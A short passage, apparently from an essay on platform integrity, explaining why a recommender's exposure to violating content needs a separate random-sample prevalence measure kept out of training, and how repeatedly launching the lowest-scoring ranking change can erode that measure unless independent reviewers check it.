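The platform can't tell from any of these penalties whether exposure has fallen. It needs a separate measure, such as the prevalence of violations in a random sample of impressions, and it shouldn't train the recommender on that sample's labels. This means paying for the reviews and giving up some of its most reliable training data. The measure can also become less reliable with use. If a team tries hundreds of ranking changes and always launches the one with the lowest measured prevalence, it will gradually favour changes that promote violations its reviewers don't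 recognise. Occasional checks by different reviewers, who have no part in launch decisions, would help to reveal this.
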